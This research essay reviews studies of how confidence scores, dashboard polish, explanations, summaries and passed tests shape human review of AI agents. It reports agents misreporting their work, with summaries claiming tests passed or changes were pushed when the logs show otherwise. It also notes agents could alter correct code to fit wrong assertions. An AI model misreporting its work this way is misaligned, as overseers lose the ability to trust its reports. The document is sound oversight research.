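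Studies that measured people's decisions have mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. In another study, cautious wording made people accept fewer of the AI's answers but did not improve their own accuracy. In a third, people's acceptance depended more on how accurate they had seen the AI to be than on its stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, although the effect of confidence varied with the quality of the AI's explanation. The same paper cites medical research in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when the AI showed its confidence.

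A well-calibrated score improves decisions only if the reviewer can do something useful when the score is low. If a monitor gives a file deletion a 50% chance of being safe and the developer cannot find out what uses the file, they can only guess or refuse.

An alarm with several levels might have an advantage over a number because it can tell people how urgently to act. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that tended to flatter them. One group saw no label. The others saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

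The plain notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI, and the more severe one lowered it no further than the milder one (trust in the AI's morals fell by 0.16 and 0.18 standard deviations, respectively). Neither warning did much to reduce the influence of the AI's advice. People can apparently accept that an AI is unreliable and still be influenced by it. These warnings described the AI in general, though, and an alarm about one particular command might work better because the reviewer would know where to look.

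None of these experiments tested colour separately, so they provide no evidence on whether a score of 70 shown in red makes people look more closely than the same score in grey, even though colour is often the most visible part of a dashboard.

### When a score counts as the decision

If people follow a score almost every time, it may be misleading to say that they make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute over credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

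EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract with that person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

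The court was worried about a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards must also apply, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

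The law protects people, so it doesn't cover a score for deleting a script. It could well apply if an agent rated job applicants and a manager rejected almost everyone with a low rating. The manager's signature on each rejection might not make the decision a human one.

The court's reasoning is also useful for thinking about reviewers who approve whatever a monitor marks green, but agreement doesn't prove that the monitor determines their decisions. A careful reviewer who checks every action will also agree almost every time with a monitor that is almost always right. To tell the two reviewers apart, one would have to change only the score and see whether the decision changed. The fault in Allegheny County's software accidentally created roughly this test.

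## Whether a polished look makes people check less

Suppose two dashboards report the same cleanup of the repository. Both list the same 14 deleted files, including the backup script, and show the same risk score. One is a cramped grey table. The other has generous spacing, a tasteful colour scheme, a chart of deletions by folder and a sentence on why each file was safe to delete. It seems plausible that developers would open the diff less often after seeing the second dashboard, but no published experiment appears to have varied only the look of an agent dashboard and counted the errors that reviewers missed. The available evidence is from cash machines, websites, news articles, charts and chatbots, and most of it measures what people say about a display, not how carefully they check it.

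People use "polish" for several things that the second dashboard has and the first lacks. The second is more attractive and easier to read. It also has trappings of evidence, which are features such as charts, decimals, badges and explanations that make a claim look well supported whether or not they support it. These three qualities could affect checking for different reasons, and possibly in opposite directions.

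### Attractive interfaces

A polished look might make people check less because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that something with one good quality has others too. A developer who likes the look of a dashboard might assume that the agent behind it is also well made.

In a 1995 study in Japan, Kurosu and Kashimura found that people expected interfaces they thought looked better to be easier to use. Noam Tractinsky repeated the study in Israel, and *Aesthetics and apparent usability* reports very high correlations between the two judgements in all three of his experiments. But the participants hadn't used the interfaces yet, and a correlation can't show which judgement came first, since someone may call a layout beautiful because it looks easy to use.

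Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, had people rate a simulated cash machine before and after using it. How good the machine looked affected how usable people thought it was, even after they had used it, but its actual usability did not.

A later experiment found nearly the reverse. In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) had 80 people find items in one of four versions of an online shop, either attractive or ugly and either easy or hard to use. The shop's looks did not affect how usable people thought it was, but people who had used the harder versions found them less attractive. Minge and Thüring (2018) found that the influence of looks disappeared once people had some experience with a product. According to *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, few researchers have varied looks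 and usability separately, so it isn't firmly established that one affects how people judge the other. A reviewer uses the same dashboard every day, so a first impression that fades may not matter much.

People also use looks to decide what to believe. In a study from the early 2000s, B. J. Fogg and colleagues asked more than 2,600 people to compare the credibility of real websites, and nearly half of the comments mentioned the design. But real websites differ in much more than design, and an organisation that pays for a good designer may also pay someone to check its facts, so looks could have been a reasonable clue to credibility.

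Song, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Trust*, removed that possibility by showing people the same data in different styles. In their first experiment, 148 people rated the credibility of bar charts from 1 to 7. Plain charts averaged 5.04, charts with bars made from realistic images 4.88, and cartoon-style charts 3.76. In the second, 160 people ranked six versions of each chart, and judged coloured bars more credible than grey ones and hand-drawn lettering less credible than an ordinary typeface.

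Decoration can therefore make a chart less credible, and a plain dashboard may look more serious than a lavish one. Style probably matters less than the rankings suggest, because people who compare six charts of the same data have little else to judge by, whereas a reviewer normally sees only one version of a dashboard.

One participant said an illustrated chart was more credible because it seemed to have taken more effort, and another because "someone was paid" to make it attractive. This reasoning is much weaker with AI, since an agent can format a careless report as neatly as a careful one.

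None of these experiments measured whether people overlooked mistakes. The closest evidence is a meta-analysis by Thielsch (2019), which found that people performed slightly better with attractive interfaces. This doesn't support the idea that an attractive design makes people careless, but using a product well is different from noticing errors in its output.

### Text and charts that are easy to read

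Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that the thing is familiar or true. A clear list of deletions could therefore feel right before the developer has considered whether any of the files were still in use.

Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong (2022), in *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations*, measured trust through investment decisions, which are closer to behaviour than ratings are. Participants decided how much to invest in two imaginary companies, one with a clean chart and the other with a chart made harder to read, for example by blurring the points or adding heavy gridlines. They tended to invest less in the company with the degraded chart.

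The reason for this result is less certain. In a separate experiment with 612 people, estimates from degraded charts were slightly less accurate than those from clean charts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). People also didn't report that the degraded charts took significantly more effort. Investors may have avoided the company because its chart looked careless, even if they had no trouble reading it.

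*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies the idea of fluency to AI. Readers could once treat fluent writing as a sign of effort, but with AI it takes almost no effort to produce, whether or not the content is true. In an experiment with 81 people, participants gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). This supports the claim that readers struggle to recognise fluent falsehoods, but it doesn't show that fluency is the reason, because the comparison didn't include clumsier text with the same errors.

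In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, eight participants said they trusted the AI partly because the charts looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws they hadn't recognised. One described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though this person's charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. But novices might have missed the same flaws in charts that looked less clear, and they could be wrong about why they trusted the AI.

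Even if clarity makes people less suspicious, it could still help them catch more errors. The proportion of reviewers who catch an error is

catch rate = share who look × share of those who notice the error

Suppose that 60% of developers examine the list of deletions on the cramped dashboard, and half of them notice the backup script. The catch rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If only 50% examine the list on the clearer dashboard but 80% of them notice the script, the catch rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. In this invented example, fewer developers examine the list on the clearer dashboard, but more notice the script, so a measure of suspicion alone can't settle whether a readable display is dangerous.

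### Brain pictures and trivial charts

A chart may persuade people because they associate charts with science, even if it tells them nothing new. Two well-known findings that seemed to show this kind of effect have not held up well in replications.

In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that people rated the scientific reasoning in articles about the brain more highly when the articles included a brain image. In the experiment with the largest effect, participants read a news article claiming that brain scans could detect criminals. Those who also saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

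Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had trouble reproducing this result when they tried to build on it, and then ran ten replications with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original data gave an estimated effect of 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). That is about a quarter of the original estimate, and the true effect could be zero. Other researchers had also failed to find the effect, and studies of mock jurors suggested that brain images had little or no influence on verdicts.

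Neuroscience language was more persuasive than brain images. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and others, in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying. They found the effect again, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). One possible reason for the difference is that the brain-scan article already contained neuroscience language, so the picture added little. Another is that most people can't connect a brain scan to anything they know, so it doesn't make the article easier to understand. Technical-sounding words in an agent's report might likewise be more persuasive than a chart beside them.

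Tal and Wansink (2014) told people about a drug trial in which 87% of the untreated group had an illness, compared with 47% of those who took the drug. Some people also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed that the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who read only the text, according to Legally Sociable's *Adding a chart to scientific findings makes it more persuasive* (2014).

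According to Discover Magazine's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, the 97% was everyone except one person, so the chart group must have had only about 30 to 40 people. Tal and Wansink ran a second experiment in which the text-only group read the numbers twice, to test whether repetition explained the result. People who saw the chart still rated the drug more effective, although they remembered the numbers no better.

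In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand how well the drug worked. In four replications with 623 people, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only slightly. If so, believing a claim more after seeing a chart isn't necessarily a mistake, because the drug in the story had a large effect.

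The original paper's standing is poor, so a claim that dashboards mislead people just by containing charts should not rest on it. FORRT's *Blinded with science* entry, in an atlas of replications, lists only one replication, by Dragicevic and Jansen, and records it as failed. Journals have retracted several of Wansink's other papers for problems such as unreliable data, but they had not retracted this one when Discover Magazine's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* appeared.

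There is even less evidence about the effect of decimals and badges. Michael and colleagues mention a 2012 experiment by Eriksson in which meaningless mathematics made people rate research abstracts more highly. A trust score of 81.2, whose decimal suggests a precision that the formula doesn't have, might have a similar effect, but reading an abstract once is quite different from using a score every day.

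### Explanations with little in them

An explanation can also pass for evidence if people are reassured that a reason exists and don't ask whether it is a good one. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. For a small job, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one. For a large job, it worked no better than giving no reason. If approval prompts work the same way, an agent's empty justification would be most effective for actions that seem minor, such as deleting one old script.

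Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use software that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. People reported similar levels of trust with the empty and real explanations. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a considerable difference in trust between those two groups.

A much larger study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured decisions. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would be about as accurate as people working alone. Participants with AI help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For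 the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, compared with people who saw only its answer and confidence. The gains and losses largely cancelled out. On the beer reviews, average accuracy was 88% with explanations and 89% without.

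The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, so they had a good opportunity to learn this. A developer who approves the deletion of a backup script may not find out for months whether that was right.

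The explanations in this study were highlighted words, a genuine attempt to show what had influenced the AI, but people didn't use them much for checking. In a sample of written comments, 29 participants said they used the explanations to read faster, and 17 said they used them to judge whether the AI's reasoning was sound. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study also followed wrong verdicts more often when they saw the AI's reasoning.

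*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports something similar for people who checked AI-generated answers against a document. When they saw an explanation written by a language model, they relied on the answers more, trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors. They didn't trust the explanation any more than they trusted the document. Asking reviewers whether they trust an agent's explanations could therefore miss the effect, because the explanations may raise their trust in the agent instead.

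But explanations don't always make people more trusting. In an experiment in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a software agent less when it fully explained its actions than when it gave no explanation, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complicated. The agent was trustworthy, so people were wrong to trust it less. Explanations that contrasted the agent's action with an alternative led to higher trust. Explanations may persuade people only if they are easy to follow.

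*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) also cites research in which people sometimes accepted advice that came with no explanation, and studies in which they believed incorrect information because it was plausible, especially when they knew little about the subject. "This file appears to be unused" is a plausible reason to delete a backup script, and only someone who knows about the server would find it suspicious.

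### Liking, trusting and checking

Studies of visual design mostly measure whether people like or trust a display. As with measures of trust in an agent, the results are weak evidence about the errors reviewers would miss.

Bansal and colleagues' survey shows how much liking and performance can differ. Some participants saw explanations written by a researcher, which included an argument for a second answer when the AI was less confident. The table compares how many of these participants found the AI's help useful with how many found it useful after seeing only its answer and confidence.

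| Task | Answer and confidence only | With the researcher's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Beer reviews** | 57% | 70% |
| **Book reviews** | 49% | 65% |
| **Logic questions** | 45% | 63% |

The explanations were more popular on every task, though the researchers did not test whether those differences were statistically significant. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on any task. A company that asked its reviewers which of the two displays to use would probably end up with the explanations and no improvement in accuracy.

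People's willingness to skip checks is a closer measure of their behaviour than how much they like a system. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people (35%) said they would accept an AI system's summaries and reports without additional checking, after using it only briefly. They had also rated the system as highly usable, but that may not be why they were willing, because the same people might have skipped the checks on a clumsier system to finish sooner. What people say they would do with a research summary may also differ from what they do when their name is on it. The paper also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface forced them to think, though they found that interface less useful.

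*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares trust directly with error detection. Participants read an AI model's reasoning, some of which contained deliberate flaws. Those who reported more trust tended to detect fewer errors (a correlation of −0.45), but trust was much more closely related to whether they agreed with the model's conclusion (0.82). Trust may have made people less careful, or noticing flaws may have made them trust the model less. Even if trust caused the whole correlation with detection, it would explain only about 20% of the variation in detection.

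### An experiment on looks alone

To test whether a dashboard's looks affect how much people check, researchers could record an agent's work once and show the recording on an attractive dashboard and a plain one, so that the agent's actions and mistakes are identical. Both dashboards would need the same wording, numbers, order of items and number of clicks to reach the diff, and they would need to run equally fast. Reviewers would need the same instructions, pay and time limit.

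Colour needs particular care because it often carries information. If only the attractive dashboard marks risky deletions in red, reviewers might catch more errors on it because the red shows them where to look. To test appearance alone, the colours would have to be purely decorative, or both versions would have to mark the same items equally clearly.

The researchers should also check beforehand, with a separate group of people, that one version is more attractive but that people can find a given file equally quickly on both. Otherwise the experiment could confuse attractiveness with ease of reading, and a null result could just mean that people didn't find the polished version more attractive. Elhamdadi and colleagues ran a check of this kind, which is how we know that the explanation for their result is uncertain.

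Testing ease of reading requires a separate comparison, between texts that differ in spacing or size but look equally professional. To test a chart, researchers could show one group the chart and another the same numbers repeated in words, as Tal and Wansink did. To test an explanation, they could compare a sentence that merely restates the action ("deleted because it was no longer needed") with no sentence at all.

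Each reviewer should see only one version, since people who see both may guess what the experiment tests. Each reviewer should also use that version for several sessions, because an effect that disappears after an hour would matter little to someone who uses the dashboard every day.

The researchers would need to record how often reviewers opened the diff, their catch rate and their false alarm rate. If the attractive version lowered both rates, it would have made reviewers more willing to approve everything. If it lowered only the catch rate, it would have made them worse at telling bad actions from good ones. If reviewers opened the diff less often but caught just as many errors, the polish might simply have saved them time.

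## How summaries, action logs and passed tests mislead reviewers

Plain displays can mislead reviewers too. An agent's steps may look sensible and its tests may pass even though the result is wrong. In two experiments published in 2026, one with an agent that uses websites and one with a coding agent, people reviewed the agent's work directly. In both, they missed around half of the errors, and their confidence was a poor indicator of which ones they had missed.

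### What summaries leave out

Reviewers often start with the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, the summaries mentioned about one action in 11.

A good summary can leave out most of an agent's actions. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 tasks done by web agents and judged that people needed only a quarter of the steps to check the answer. But a reader can't tell whether a summary omits the steps that matter. In the coding sessions, summaries were only 1.6 percentage points less complete when a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete summary is a weak warning sign.

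Some claims in agents' summaries had no supporting action in the logs. One summary read "All tests pass", but the agent had searched the test files without running them. Another agent reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. The sample was not representative, so this proportion may not hold for claims in general. A small AI model that judged the same claims found support for 66, compared with 36 by hand, which is a reason for caution about having one model check another's summary.

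Summaries may also describe the plan better than the work. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). A developer who approved the plan might read a summary that matches it and never learn that the agent did something else. But part of this correlation is built into the measure, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, its summary can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Nobody read the summaries as part of this study, so it can't show how many readers they would mislead.

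### The aquarium passes

A reviewer who distrusts the summary can read the trace instead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in three studies of 12 people each. The participants all worked for one large technology company and knew about agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its trace shows the planned steps, each action with a short explanation, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

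In the first study, people ran the agent on several tasks. One was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two, visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

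These errors are easy to miss because the agent looked up the prices, multiplied and compared, roughly as a person would. The estimated price is one line in a long trace, and the calculation that uses it can be correct. One participant did notice a problem, that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

Since people found the trace long and repetitive, the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study:

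- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A specification display listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

For the aquarium question, a flowchart might show that the agent looked up the prices and calculated the saving. A specification could list the assumption that the family lives outside Washington, which a parent in Seattle would immediately know is wrong.

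Participants used each display to judge three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The original trace was always available too.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| **Citations** | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| **Requirements and assumptions** | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

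The order fits the idea that people overlook errors when a display emphasises the process. But each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements, and the flowchart and specification differ by six. People could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

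The participants' explanations are better evidence of why they missed errors. Half of them said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Four cited the presence of supporting evidence. Similarly, people in the DeepMind fact-checking study accepted more wrong verdicts when they saw the AI's reasoning.

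Looking at the process did help some participants find errors. One realised that the agent had recommended hikes for families without checking whether the reviewers had children. An overview of the process can reveal a missing step, but it is much less likely to reveal one that the agent carried out badly, because the flowchart shows "looked up the prices" whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

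### Faster and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the original trace. It added requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked one that was uncertain, and a red cross marked one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants used the original trace for one set of four tasks and the new display for another. Two answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced which set went with which display.

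The averages in the paper imply the counts in this table.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers caught** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Right answers rejected** | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Overall accuracy** | 73% | 77% |
| **Average time to catch a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Average confidence after catching one (out of 7)** | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| **Average confidence after missing one (out of 7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

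The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors faster, but they became more confident in their judgment when they missed one.

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and c is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. For the time taken to catch an error, the calculation is

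g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect was 0.18 on overall accuracy and 0.85 on confidence in missed errors.

All three estimates are very uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval is −1.54 to 0.12 for time, −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy and 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence in missed errors. The results therefore don't rule out that the new display makes people considerably more accurate, or that it barely affects their confidence.

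The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to that confidence, though they didn't test a version without them. They filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, reviewers saw a tick. One participant complained that the ticks made the display seem completely confident.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters intact, so a reviewer can check or correct them directly. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and used HANSEL for half of the tasks. For the other half, they had the agent's answer and links to its sources. They could also consult the full trace for every task.

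With HANSEL, people took 130 seconds on average to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, but they corrected only slightly more wrong answers (19 of 28 instead of 17), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right. HANSEL still seems useful, because a reviewer who checks each answer faster can check more answers.

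### When the tests pass

Developers can run tests on code, but tests can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

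In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. Its program ignored refunds, but it passed the tests. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen the problem, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. For 34 of the 43 unfixed defects, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. One participant said of the supplied tests and another test run that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

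Most participants did more than run the supplied tests. The researchers traced what went wrong each time.

| What the participant did | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| **Relied on the supplied tests alone** | 6 |
| **Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check the code** | 23 |
| **Looked for a specific problem, but not the one in the program** | 5 |
| **Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it** | 5 |
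| **Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it** | 4 |

The number of times reviewers test an agent's work would therefore be a poor measure of what they catch. In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant had made an additional check. An interface that reminded these participants to check might have led them to rerun the same unhelpful example. The five who produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it needed help interpreting their results.

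The share of participants who recognised the defect rose from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second. More frequent checking doesn't explain the improvement, since about 92% made additional checks in the first round and 91% in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three programs, which may have taught them what to look for. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant got this feedback and there was no comparison group.

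Time on task separated success from failure more clearly than confidence did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself rather than checking. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

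Eye movements seemed at first to distinguish success from failure, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person. Heart measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish them either. A company could not use these measurements to tell which of its reviewers had missed something.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough (out of 5) on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, so they couldn't show which of two people had checked more carefully.

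Programmers more skilled in Python also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time, but only one in 12 fixed a defect that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

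### How long a failure keeps people alert

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which people check more after noticing a failure and less after each success. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person said an AI's invented citation "snapped me out of it".

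The evidence for such a rapid decline is weak, though. The 11 cases came from just six people, and one more repair would have doubled the success rate to 18%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The drop to 9% also looks too large to mean only that the extra care wore off after one success. In that case, the six people should have returned to about 39%, the rate at which participants fixed hidden defects they met before the visible failure in a round. Chance or differences between the participants probably explain part of the gap. Participants fixed hidden defects about as often after a visible failure as before one, so visible failures had no clear lasting benefit either.

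### What a pass is worth

A sensible process and a passed test are both evidence that a result is good, but people can easily overestimate how strong that evidence is. Its strength depends on how much more often it appears with good results than with bad ones.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, ten of which contain a defect. The tests detect six of the defects, and the other four involve something the tests don't cover, such as a server that runs a backup script. All 90 good changes pass, along with the four undetected bad ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 4 in 94, or about 4%. This makes a pass useful evidence, but it provides no reassurance about the defects that the tests don't cover, since all four are still there.

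Likewise, an agent that finds the youth price of the aquarium passes and one that estimates it follow almost the same steps, so sensible steps are weak evidence that the price is right. They are better evidence that the agent understood the question. Sensible steps may therefore persuade people because they help reveal some errors, unlike the empty reasons in Langer's photocopier experiment.

Having agents write more tests won't necessarily help. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) examined 114,134 code changes in 391 Java projects and compared those made with the help of agents to those with no detectable sign of one. Changes made with agents added tests more often. But in the 95 projects where Milanese could measure how much of the changed code the tests ran, the study found no detectable difference. More passing tests may therefore not mean that the tests covered more of the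 change. Even when a test runs a line of code, it may not check that the line does what the developer wanted.

Tests can also be wrong, and people are not very good at noticing. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by AI models. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets some condition. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell good assertions from bad ones to some extent but leaned towards accepting them. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in either case.

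If a developer accepts a wrong test assertion, an agent might change a correct program until it satisfies the assertion, and the tests would then pass because the program is wrong.

Explanations of the assertions didn't improve people's judgements overall. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion checked made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 compared with 3.99). People were also less accurate with these than with exact explanations. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would presumably make fewer mistakes.

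### Reviewing at work

Reviewers might do worse at work than in these experiments. Participants knew that their job was to judge the agent's output. They also had much more reason to check it than people reviewing an agent that is nearly always right, since half of the answers in the third Microsoft study and two thirds of the programs in the coding study were wrong.

However, participants had nothing of their own to lose. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. The Microsoft sessions also lasted only an hour, too short to show how people review an agent they have used for months. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures.

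Watching an agent while it works doesn't clearly solve the problem. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and Dizon, 2026), a small study, found that software engineers became less engaged with a coding agent's work as a task went on. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. The arrangement more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. Plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

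Chen and colleagues' interviews suggest that people intervened only when they recognised that their judgement was needed. A developer would probably recognise this if an agent were about to delete a customer database, but probably not if it were about to delete an old script along with 13 other unused files, even while watching and able to stop the agent with one click.

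## How to test whether an interface supports calibrated trust

To find out which of two displays helps reviewers catch more of an agent's mistakes, a company can put known mistakes into the agent's work and count how many of them reviewers stop with each display, along with how many good actions they wrongly stop. This is a better test than asking reviewers which display they like and how much they trust the agent, or measuring how often they approve and how long they take. Those measures are easy to collect, but any of them can improve while reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

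### Satisfaction, trust, approvals and time

Satisfaction can't settle the question, since Bansal and colleagues' participants liked explanations that didn't make them more accurate.

Stated trust is somewhat more closely related to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less. A display that gets reviewers to open the evidence might therefore lower the trust they report, and a company that wanted high trust ratings would reject it.

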